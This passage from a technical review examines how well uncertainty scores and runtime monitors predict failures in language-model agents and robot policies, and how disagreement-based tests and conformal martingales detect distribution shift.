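A signal can also score well by tracking how hard each task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten runs the same risk.

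They therefore compared failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. On one large collection of coding runs, a predictor that read the record scored 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.60 after ten. On another collection, produced by a stronger model, its score stayed at about 0.50 through twenty turns. Across 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict in more capable models, which is discouraging for monitoring the best agents this way.

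On τ²-bench, the same researchers scored each run without looking at it, using only how often the agent's other attempts at the task had failed. The median AUROC was 0.855, higher than any of TRACER's results, although the models were not all the same. TRACER may still detect real breakdowns, but we can't tell from its AUROC how much of its success comes from recognising hard requests. The same doubt applies to the outside monitor and to the TerminalBench results.

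*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence for early prediction. It trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small models playing a crafting game and shopping online. For one model in the game, the AUROC was 0.86 after the first round. Stopping runs that were predicted to fail cut the generated text by 60% while keeping about 90% of the successes. However, these scores compare runs of different tasks, and activations in the first round may mainly reflect how hard the recipe is. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar classifiers on two coding models and compared runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.51.

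The distinction matters when an operator has to decide whether this attempt has gone wrong and a fresh one might succeed. It matters less for saving compute, since a run on a hopeless task is worth stopping regardless of how the problem was detected.

### Stopping, correcting or starting again

An early alarm has to save more than it costs. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict failure from a coding agent's three most recent steps. Their monitor had an AUROC of 0.64 at the fifth step when it was tested on GPT-5.6 Luna doing a standard set of programming tasks. With a cautious threshold, it stopped about six of 119 failing runs and three of 306 successful ones, which lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. Using large models as monitors raised that cost by 8% to 117%, mainly because they were expensive to run. Claude Opus 5, monitoring another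 agent, ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study but still raised the cost by 35%.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to estimate how good a monitor must be for stopping runs early to help an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget. In one collection of runs, the monitor's AUROC within a task had to reach 0.84 to 0.93 by the fifth turn, depending on the budget, but the early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

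Correcting a run is riskier than stopping one that would have failed anyway, because the correction can derail a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off as

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%, for a gain of between four and five percentage points. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only 40% of the time would lose 29 points.

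The monitor predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, yet its warnings and forced retries lowered one model's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64% to at most 38.5%. The mildest version of these interventions did not affect another model. The outcome depended more on how the agent responded to the interruption than on how well the monitor predicted failure.

Li and colleagues compared intervening during a task with waiting until the end. One method made the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted the task and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks.

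The alarms were more accurate at the end of a run, which helps to explain this. Halfway through, 68% of runs below the 80% threshold went on to fail, barely above the 62% failure rate for all runs. At the end, 88% of runs below the 90% threshold had failed, and these runs accounted for 76% of all failures. But a restart also gives the agent a fresh attempt, and the comparison did not include random restarts. The comparison therefore supports waiting until the end, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the confidence signal.

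### Disagreement between models, token by token

A second model can also be consulted while the first is writing. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, solve mathematics problems while the stronger Qwen3-8B gave its own probabilities for each next token. They measured disagreement at each position as

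s = −Σ p_small(y) × ln p_strong(y),

summed over every possible next token y. Suppose the small model gives two tokens 90% and 10%. If the strong model gives them the same probabilities, s is 0.33. If it gives them 1% and 99%, s is 4.15.

Most of the disagreement fell on a few tokens. The 1% of tokens with the most disagreement clustered about 5% of the way into the solution and rarely appeared after the first 20%. Words that set out a plan made up 14% of these tokens, compared with 2% of all the tokens the researchers classified.

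The researchers averaged the 100 highest values in each solution to identify wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.773 on one set of problems and 0.851 on an easier one, compared with 0.718 and 0.817 for the small model's own entropy. Because those 100 values come from the finished solution, this method detects wrong answers only after the solution is complete. The peaks come early, so prediction is plausible, but a test would have to use only the opening of each solution.

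Gorbett and Jana averaged a second model's surprisal over every token and found a weaker signal on school mathematics than Shen and colleagues did. Concentrating on the peaks may help, but the two studies also used different models. In four of Gorbett and Jana's model pairs, the first model's own entropy scored only 0.56 to 0.66 on the benchmark where Shen and colleagues' baseline scored 0.817.

Shen and colleagues also let the strong model choose the next token wherever disagreement peaked. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 13% to 29%, while replacing 25% at random raised it to 26%. In an analysis of 400 problems, the replacements at peak disagreement corrected 152 wrong answers and made three right answers wrong. This is a much better ratio than Vasudev and colleagues found, perhaps because the small model received a better next token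 instead of a warning that it was failing. But the strong model had to process every token to find those positions, and it averaged 78% when it solved the problems itself.

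## Do the signals give early warning in robots?

Several research groups have built monitors to warn of failures in robots that run on a learned policy, a neural network trained on demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. The policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. An observer can read the planned movements, so researchers can test fairly directly whether an uncertainty signal adds any information beyond these outputs.

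### How a runtime monitor works

At every decision, a runtime monitor computes a score, such as how unfamiliar the camera image is, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A constant threshold can work badly because a score that is normal while the gripper closes on a cup may indicate a problem while the arm moves through empty air. Many recent monitors therefore use a conformal threshold that varies with time. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes how to construct one using only successful runs.

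1. Record the scores from a set of successful runs and split the runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score μ(t) at each moment t, and a width m(t) for how far scores at that moment normally stray from the average.
3. For each run in the second group, find its largest excess at any moment, R = max over t of (s(t) − μ(t)) / m(t), where s(t) is the run's score.
4. Choose a value q that most of these excesses do not exceed, and set the threshold at μ(t) + q × m(t).

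Suppose the second group has 19 runs and the developer accepts false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The rule for split conformal prediction then sets q to the 18th smallest excess, say 1.4. If the average score is 2 and the width is 0.5 while the arm moves freely, the threshold there is 2.7. If the average is 5 and the width is 2 during the grasp, the threshold rises to 7.8. A score of 4 would then set off the alarm in free movement but not during the grasp.

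Step 3 uses the largest excess in the whole run because a single crossing is enough for a false alarm. A simpler method sets a separate threshold at each moment so that 5% of successful runs exceed it. If a run had 20 moments with independent scores, 64% of successful runs would set off the alarm at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real scores change gradually, so the false alarm rate is usually lower than that, but still above 5%.

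### What the threshold guarantees

The threshold limits false alarms. In the example, a new successful run has at least a 90% chance of staying below it throughout, provided the run is exchangeable with those in the second group.

The monitor was calibrated only on successful runs, so the guarantee does not cover how many failures it catches, and even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee.

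It also stops holding when conditions change. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, calibrated monitors on a towel-folding robot under normal conditions, then crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Under changes like this, many monitors raised alarms on most successful runs. Some of those runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis, but an operator would soon learn to ignore them.

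Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a monitor for such changes. They started from SAFE, a monitor trained on successful and failed runs to estimate risk from the policy's internal activations. To its training and calibration data they added runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions. They scored the result by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. Flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the monitor beat that baseline only with the second policy. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that the method may still fail under changes unlike the ones they added.

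### FAIL-Detect and FIPER

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for their monitor, FAIL-Detect. The most consistent score measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A network learns to convert observations from successful demonstrations into ordinary random noise, and it converts unfamiliar observations into unusually large noise. They tested the scores on four simulated tasks, with the camera shifted by 10 cm partway through some runs, and on two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. The best scores averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot.

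On average, the best scores also triggered the alarm before a successful run would have finished. STAC, an earlier method, usually triggered the alarm after that point and was about 40 times slower to compute. It samples 256 plans at each step and measures how far they diverge from the previous step's plans.

An alarm that sounds before the task would usually finish can still come too late. In the examples Xu and colleagues illustrate, the score jumped as a part slipped from the gripper, or as the robot dropped a hammer while passing it between its arms. An operator watching the robot would have noticed the problem at about the same time.

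In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combined two kinds of uncertainty to try to warn earlier. Their monitor, FIPER, measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal representation of the image is. It also samples many plans for the same moment and computes their entropy. They chose entropy over spread because a robot can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Plans that form two tight clusters have a large spread even though the policy has two clear routes, whereas scattered plans suggest that it has none. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores, each summed over a short recent window, exceed their thresholds.

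The tests used three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking them and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best of four earlier methods. It detected about 91% of failures, with alarms coming on average at 30% of the maximum run length, but it also raised alarms on 35% of successful runs.

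Those results use a separate threshold at each moment, and the guarantee on false alarms does not cover such thresholds. With the whole-run threshold, false alarms fell to 16% of successful runs, but alarms came later, at 47% of the maximum run length on average, and the share of failures caught fell to 72%. The 16% is still above the 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues aimed for, perhaps because many of the test runs took place under altered conditions.

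Balanced accuracy gives a late alarm as much credit as an early one, so Römer and colleagues proposed time-weighted accuracy:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (average credit for failed runs + share of successful runs left unflagged).

A missed failure scores 0, and a caught failure scores 1 minus the alarm time as a fraction of the maximum run length, so an alarm halfway through scores 0.5. A monitor scores 0.5 overall if it flags every run immediately, flags none, or flags only the failures but at the last moment. FIPER averaged 0.65, and the best earlier method averaged 0.60.

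### A clock as a failure detector

In many robot tests, a successful run stops as soon as the task is done, while a failed run continues to a time limit, so the number of steps elapsed predicts failure without any information about the robot. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *EgoOddball* by replacing FIPER's score with a step counter and leaving the calibration and alarm rules unchanged. The last column of the table covers only runs still in progress at a quarter of the maximum length, where the step counter always scores 0.5.

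| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Balanced accuracy: clock | Time-weighted accuracy: FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy: clock | FIPER's balanced accuracy, runs in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.547 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| Pushing a T-shape | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Folding a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.669 |
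| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | Too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. On the T-shape task, every failed run lasted until the 38-step limit. Both monitors caught nearly all the failures, but the clock wrongly flagged 6% of successful runs, compared with 56% for FIPER.

To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new simulated runs of one policy and changed only the stopping rule. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run lasted equally long and 0.965 when runs stopped at success.

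#### The most that run length can earn

A developer can calculate how well a clock could do before testing any monitor. A clock that sounds after step τ flags exactly the runs that last longer than τ. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful runs that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the share of failed runs that have. The clock catches 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and leaves F_S(τ) of the successes unflagged, so its balanced accuracy is

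½ × (1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)).

The ceiling is this expression's value at the step where the gap between the two shares is widest. If the gap is widest at step 30, when 90% of successful runs and 5% of failed runs have ended, the ceiling is ½ × (1 + 0.90 − 0.05) = 0.925.

Li and colleagues computed the ceiling, the best balanced accuracy a clock could reach, for 25 published collections of runs. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of them, so a monitor with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on such data may have done no better than a clock with a well-chosen threshold. On the stacking task the ceiling was about 0.99, but the clock in the table scored 0.5 because its threshold came from calibration runs and suited the test runs badly.

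STAC is especially prone to this problem because its published alarm rule adds up the inconsistency between plans over the whole run, so the total grows with time. On the runs its developers released, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.89 to 1.00, and no version of STAC was clearly better. A quarter of the way through the simulated runs, STAC scored 0.49 to 0.63 on those still in progress. Römer and colleagues had already noticed that such totals separate failures from successes mainly by the length of the run, which is why FIPER uses a short window.

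#### Runs still in progress

The comparison in the table's last column removes the clock's advantage. It includes only runs that are still going at a fixed step, and it is based on whether the monitor has flagged each one by then. These runs have all lasted equally long, so a clock has flagged either all of them or none.

On this test, FIPER was clearly better than chance only for sorting and stacking. On the T-shape task, it was no better than chance at any of the points checked, despite its balanced accuracy of 0.712 over full runs. The unfamiliarity score alone (0.575 for sorting and 0.650 for stacking) did at least as well on those two tasks as it did combined with the entropy of the sampled plans, so disagreement among plans added nothing measurable to the early warning there.

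The comparison leaves out the quickest successes, so each checkpoint tests a different mix of runs. Two of the five tasks also had only 20 test runs in total.

#### The result in FIPER's favour

The clock never significantly exceeded FIPER's time-weighted accuracy, and it was clearly worse on the stacking and pretzel tasks. It can't raise an alarm until most successful runs would have ended, and by then the metric gives little credit for detecting a failure. Li and colleagues had said in advance that they would count this outcome as a positive finding.

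Some rules based on run length can still score well on time-weighted accuracy. A clock set to the best possible step could reach 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on the T-shape task, slightly above FIPER's 0.617 and 0.554. FIPER's figures are also somewhat too high, because Römer and colleagues chose its window and threshold type using results from the test runs. When Li and colleagues made that choice on one half of the runs and tested on the other, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by an average of 0.04.

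### Monitors that read the robot's actions

If the robot's movements already reveal trouble, a developer may not need a separate uncertainty signal. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses only two numbers, both taken from the planned movements. They are the size of the current plan and how far it differs from the previous plan over the period both plans cover. If the previous plan had the gripper 3 cm to the left at a given moment and the new plan has it 3 cm to the right, the policy has changed the planned position by 6 cm. A small network trained on successful and failed runs turns the two numbers into a probability of failure.

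Huang and colleagues scored each monitor on the first quarter of every run, across nine combinations of policy, benchmark and task split. ActProbe's mean AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the best version of SAFE and 0.65 for a version of the unfamiliarity score from FAIL-Detect. ActProbe's lead over SAFE grew to 0.09 on tasks absent from training.

ActProbe's lead over FIPER was much smaller. In the one setting where Huang and colleagues compared the two, ActProbe scored 0.70 on familiar tasks and 0.72 on new ones, while FIPER scored 0.67 and 0.71 without having learned from any failures. The departure from the previous plan is itself a kind of disagreement between the policy and its earlier output, so ActProbe shows that one useful form of uncertainty can be measured from the outputs without sampling extra plans. Sampling extra plans to measure disagreement did not help. With the same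 type of network, it scored about two points lower than the overlap between consecutive plans.

Run length may also have helped ActProbe. If Huang and colleagues measured the first quarter against each run's own length, as their definition suggests, it would end at step 10 in a successful run of 40 steps and at step 25 in a failed run of 100. The monitor receives the step number as an input, so a monitor that used only the step number could do well too. They did not test one. In a small trial on a real robot, ActProbe gave the right verdict on 11 of 24 runs, compared with five for SAFE and the 12 expected from a coin toss.

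#### Predicting the result of a planned action

Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, has two parts. One estimates risk from the current camera images. The other predicts how the monitor's internal summary of the scene will look after the planned movements, and estimates risk from that prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if either part crosses its threshold. Because either part can cause a false alarm, if each is allowed a false alarm rate of 15%, the pair may reach 30%. In one test at that setting, ReAP raised alarms on 21 of 75 successful runs, or 28%.

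The table shows results averaged over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. Alarm times are fractions of the run, and a missed failure counts as an alarm time of 1.

| Monitor | Learns from failed runs? | Time-weighted accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, both parts | Yes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| ReAP, current images only | Yes | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
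| Unfamiliarity of the policy's internal state (RND) | No | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| FIPER | No | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| FAIL-Detect's unfamiliarity score | No | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

ReAP kept most of its lead over the uncertainty monitors even without the planned actions. In that form, it is a classifier trained on examples of failure, and it beat every measure of unfamiliarity on time-weighted accuracy. Adding the planned actions raised that accuracy by about 0.02. SAFE also had examples of failure but did no better than RND, so such examples are not enough by themselves.

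Liu and colleagues also measured lead time, which the other studies did not. They had a vision-language model mark roughly when each failed run began to go wrong, and compared that moment with the time of the alarm. ReAP's alarms came before that moment by an average of 8% of the run for one policy and 5% for another. FIPER's came after it by 49% and 18%. Two methods based on uncertainty about the action, STAC and Diff-DAgger, gave leads of 8% and 12% for the second policy, but their balanced accuracy was 0.58 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Alarms raised at random would often be early too, so those leads are weak evidence that the methods detect failures early. All these averages leave out failures that the monitor missed.

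#### Which comparisons control for run length

| Study | How it deals with run length | Did its developers test a clock? |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Compares alarm times with the average successful run | No |
| FIPER | Scores a short recent window and reports time-weighted accuracy | No |
| SAFE | Cuts every run of a task to the length of the shortest | No |
| ActProbe | Scores the first quarter of each run | No |
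| ReAP | Reports time-weighted accuracy | No |
| EgoOddball | Compares runs in progress at the same step, or runs of equal length | Yes |

Of these, only SAFE's cut and the EgoOddball comparisons prevent elapsed time alone from separating failed and successful runs of the same task. When the results cover several tasks, a monitor can still score well under SAFE's cut by recognising hard tasks, as with the language-model agents. On one of SAFE's published collections, Li and colleagues could predict failure with an AUROC of 0.843 using only how often other runs of the same task had failed.

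### What uncertainty adds to the robot's movements

Li and colleagues ran the strictest tests of whether uncertainty signals improve prediction. They started with a predictor that used the robot's own positions and movements, then added a score for how unfamiliar the camera image was. In 1,248 new simulated runs of two tasks, all 60 steps long, adding the score raised the AUROC by 0.0035. The increase was probably real (the 95% interval ran from 0.0007 to 0.0062), but they had decided beforehand that anything below 0.02 would be too small to matter in practice. The score improved prediction on one task and worsened it on the other.

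In an earlier test of 416 runs, the predictor's AUROC a quarter of the way through was 0.715 from positions and movements and 0.726 with the unfamiliarity score added, a difference that could be due to chance. The test did not count under the researchers' rules because one task had only four successful runs still in progress.

They also tried an ensemble of five small networks that predict the robot's next movement, and used the prediction error, scaled by the ensemble's uncertainty, as a warning. It raised the AUROC by 0.01 over a predictor based on the task, the elapsed time and the robot's motion, again short of the 0.02 target. A single simple model did about as well as the five networks. (A later section covers ensembles of larger learned world models.)

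On the evidence so far, someone who can read a robot's position and planned movements gains very little early warning from an uncertainty score. The robot's movements already reflect what its cameras recorded. But these tests used only a few simulated tasks and fairly simple scores. A better signal might add more, particularly when the scene has changed and the robot has not yet reacted.

The real-robot tests did not examine whether an early alarm would have prevented a failure. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms without letting them affect the robot, and Huang and colleagues applied ActProbe to their real runs after the runs had finished. In simulation, Huang and colleagues did act on the alarms. While training a policy, they stopped runs that ActProbe predicted would fail, and the policy reached its usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer steps. Some of that reduction came from starting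 a new run immediately after each success, which requires no monitor.

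## Do the signals notice that conditions have changed?

An uncertainty signal would be most useful when conditions differ from those the model was trained on. The outcomes will eventually show the harm, but people who act on the model's output want a warning before then.

Conditions can change in two ways. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, such as when new lighting alters every image from a robot's camera. In a concept shift, the same input leads to a different outcome, such as when the same push sends a block farther because the floor has become slippery.

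### Disagreement in a learned world model

A world model predicts what a robot will observe next if it takes a given action, so a planner can compare actions before trying them. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested whether an ensemble of world models disagrees more after the world has changed. The ensemble uses DINO-WM, which passes each camera image through a fixed, pretrained vision network and predicts that network's output for the next image. In the simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block.

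The researchers trained three predictors, then built a separate readout that converts each prediction into a block position, so they could measure errors in pixels. They simulated each of 200 runs twice with the same starting positions and actions, once with a change partway through and once without. At each step, the predictors received the last three real images and predicted one step ahead. The table shows each quantity after the change, divided by its value in the unchanged run.

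| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Gap between the prediction and the next image | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, prediction error nearly tripled, but ensemble disagreement fell by almost a quarter. New lighting, which didn't change the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. An alarm set to flag 5% of unchanged runs flagged only 2% of runs on the slippery floor.

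The shove could not affect disagreement at first, because the images the predictors received did not yet show the displaced block. Two steps later the images did show it, and disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its value in the unchanged runs.

Disagreement usually rose when the block moved more, and the block moved about twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen there. Instead it fell, and the fall was even larger when Khan and Šiljak compared steps with equal movement.

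#### Why disagreement did not rise

The images contained evidence of the slippery floor. A simple classifier given the vision network's output for the same three images told slippery runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, although it may have relied partly on the block being in a different place by then.

The predictors made almost no use of that evidence. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the latest one, which removed every sign of motion, and the error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. When they used earlier images from a different run instead, the error rose by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used the content of the earlier images but hardly used the block's motion between them. The published DINO-WM model, which had much more training, behaved the same way.

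During training, the block's motion helped little in predicting the next image. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the latest image and the action almost determine the next image. Friction also never varied in the training data.

This is why Khan and Šiljak doubt that more varied members would help, though they did not test this. Members with different starting weights may extrapolate differently from the information they use, but if none of them uses the block's motion, they all predict as if the floor were normal. The researchers expect training with several levels of friction to fix this case, but the next environment may differ in something else that the training data held constant. Their account better explains why disagreement failed to rise than why it fell.

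#### Comparing predictions with what happened

The gap between the prediction and the next image responds to the slippery floor, because the new image shows the floor's effect whether or not the predictors can anticipate it. With alarms set to flag 5% of unchanged runs, the alarm on this gap flagged 85% of runs after the shove, compared with 6% for the alarm on disagreement. The next image is in effect a label for each prediction, available a moment later without anyone having to add one.

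But it arrives only after the robot has acted. A large gap can stop the robot before its next step but cannot help a planner choose between untried actions. Some planners penalise disagreement to help them choose, as a later section discusses.

The study covers one simulated task and one type of world model. Its three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model, which affects the alarm rates more than the ratios in the table. The position readout was also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels, compared with a typical prediction error of 7.9. Correcting for this raised the slippery-floor ratio from 2.79 to 3.04, so readout error does not explain the result.

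#### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

Disagreement was informative under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 when the model predicted 15 steps ahead using its own predictions as input.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found a similar limit with five networks that predict the results of a simulated running robot's actions. When the robot acted as it normally would on its task, the networks' disagreement had a correlation of 0.68 with prediction error. When it took random actions, the correlation was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. This is a worse sign for ensembles than the slippery floor, because the actions are part of the input, and members are supposed to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

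Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for these predictors. When Vakalis applied the same formula unchanged to two other types of world model, it ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone. The tests of disagreement cover one task. The 0.68 and 0.03 refer to errors in the vision network's output, which may not match errors in the robot's position.

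### Searching for models that disagree

A monitor that checks a whole batch of cases can combine evidence too weak to judge any single case. It should also ignore harmless changes. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives the example of blacking out the corners of images of handwritten digits. Every image changes, but a classifier still classifies nearly all of them correctly because the digits are in the middle. By contrast, a classifier for heart disease had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from Cleveland and Hungary but 0.42 on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, even though the individual measurements looked similar in both groups.

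*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a method that tests for harmful changes without labels for the new cases. Detectron trains new classifiers to disagree, rather than relying on disagreement that arises by chance, as an ordinary ensemble does.

1. Train a new classifier to give the right answers on the old training data and to contradict the deployed model on the new cases.
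2. Set aside the new cases on which it succeeds, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed model on the rest. Use up to five classifiers.
3. Compute the share of new cases on which at least one classifier disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with fresh batches of familiar cases, and raise an alarm if the share for the new cases is above the 95th percentile of those results.

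A classifier can hardly disagree with the deployed model on new cases that resemble the old ones without also getting old cases wrong. It can easily disagree on unfamiliar cases, because the old data constrain it little there. The training objective gives priority to the old data. With 20 new cases, each disagreement counts 1/21 as much as a correct answer on an old case, so disagreeing on all 20 counts for less than getting one old case right.

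Detectron needs the original training data and new training runs for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which avoids both. D3M requires a model trained so that its last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each label. For each batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of answers from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with familiar batches.

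The table shows how often each method detected three shifts that reduced accuracy: a newer collection of small photographs, lymph-node slides from another hospital, and the heart patients.

| Method | Photographs, 10 cases | Photographs, 50 cases | Slides, 10 cases | Slides, 50 cases | Heart patients, 10 cases | Heart patients, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
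| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% | 38% | 69% |

On the slides, Detectron detected the change almost every time with just ten unlabelled cases, while an ordinary ensemble usually missed it. The comparison favours D3M because its false-alarm limit was 10%, compared with 5% for the other methods. D3M's detection rate for 50 heart patients also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten training runs.

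All three shifts were harmful, so those tests do not show whether the methods also raise alarms for harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M for this on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on patients admitted before 2018 and applied it to later half-years, where its performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other methods did. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then applied it to data that included older patients, performance dropped, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

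*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, CALD, which applies the idea to models that make predictions for a new table of data without retraining. CALD briefly trains the model's output layers to contradict the model's own answers on a new batch while staying correct on a set of labelled cases. If performance on the labelled cases drops unusually little, the new batch is probably unlike familiar data. Across 14 datasets, CALD did at least as well as the alternatives on harmful shifts and raised fewer alarms on harmless ones. Its theorem guarantees detection only for extreme shifts, and the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where the researchers checked it. They also used known shifts to choose a training setting for their main comparison, so the false-alarm guarantee does not cover those results.

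None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift, because the new inputs look like the old ones. For example, if a new strain of bacteria made an infection more dangerous for children, the patients' records on admission might look the same as before. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that covariate shift is the only kind that anyone can identify without labels.

### Betting against "no change"

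A conformal test martingale checks cases one at a time for as long as a model is in use, relying on the same ranking argument as conformal prediction sets. Each new case gets a nonconformity score, and its p-value is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high. If the score is the fifth highest of 100, the p-value is 0.05. As long as the cases are exchangeable and the program breaks ties at random, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the earlier ones. After a shift, unusual cases usually produce more low p-values than expected.

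The program bets against uniformity. Suppose it starts with a stake of 1, and each case multiplies the stake by 1.5 if p is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. If 15 of 20 values are low, the stake grows to

1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 13.7.

If only ten are low, it shrinks to about 0.06. The program raises an alarm when the stake reaches a chosen level c, and Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits false alarms:

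P(the stake ever reaches c, although nothing has changed) ≤ 1/c.

If a gambler starts with a stake of 1, makes only fair bets, and stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, the average final stake is still 1. If more than one such gambler in 20 reached 20, the average would be higher than 1. So with c = 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the monitor runs for years. In the example, one more low value would raise the stake to 20.5 and trigger the alarm.

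Monitors used in practice usually bet in both directions, because a shift can also make cases look more typical than before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one bet that multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p and another that multiplies it by 0.5 + p, and moves money between them based on earlier p-values.

With a score based only on the input, such as a picture's distance from its nearest neighbours in the calibration set, the monitor needs no labels but can detect only covariate shifts. With a score that includes the true answer, such as the size of the prediction error, it can also detect a concept shift, but only after the outcomes arrive.

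The guarantee also assumes that the scores would be exchangeable if nothing had changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions this assumption for models that keep adapting during use, because such a model helps produce the scores meant to reveal its failures.

#### Shifts that come late

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) develops conformal martingales as a guide to when a model needs retraining. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that the standard version is not the best possible detector of changes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives two reasons it can be slow to detect them.

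One problem is that cases from after the shift join the pool used for comparison. If 500 cases precede a shift and 500 follow it, half of the pool already reflects the new conditions, so the next new case no longer looks unusual. Comparing every case with a fixed reference set avoids this, but that set is only a sample, so each bet needs a correction for sampling error. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, a standard formula gives a correction of about 0.043. The stake grows reliably only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than that, so a small permanent shift may never set off the alarm.

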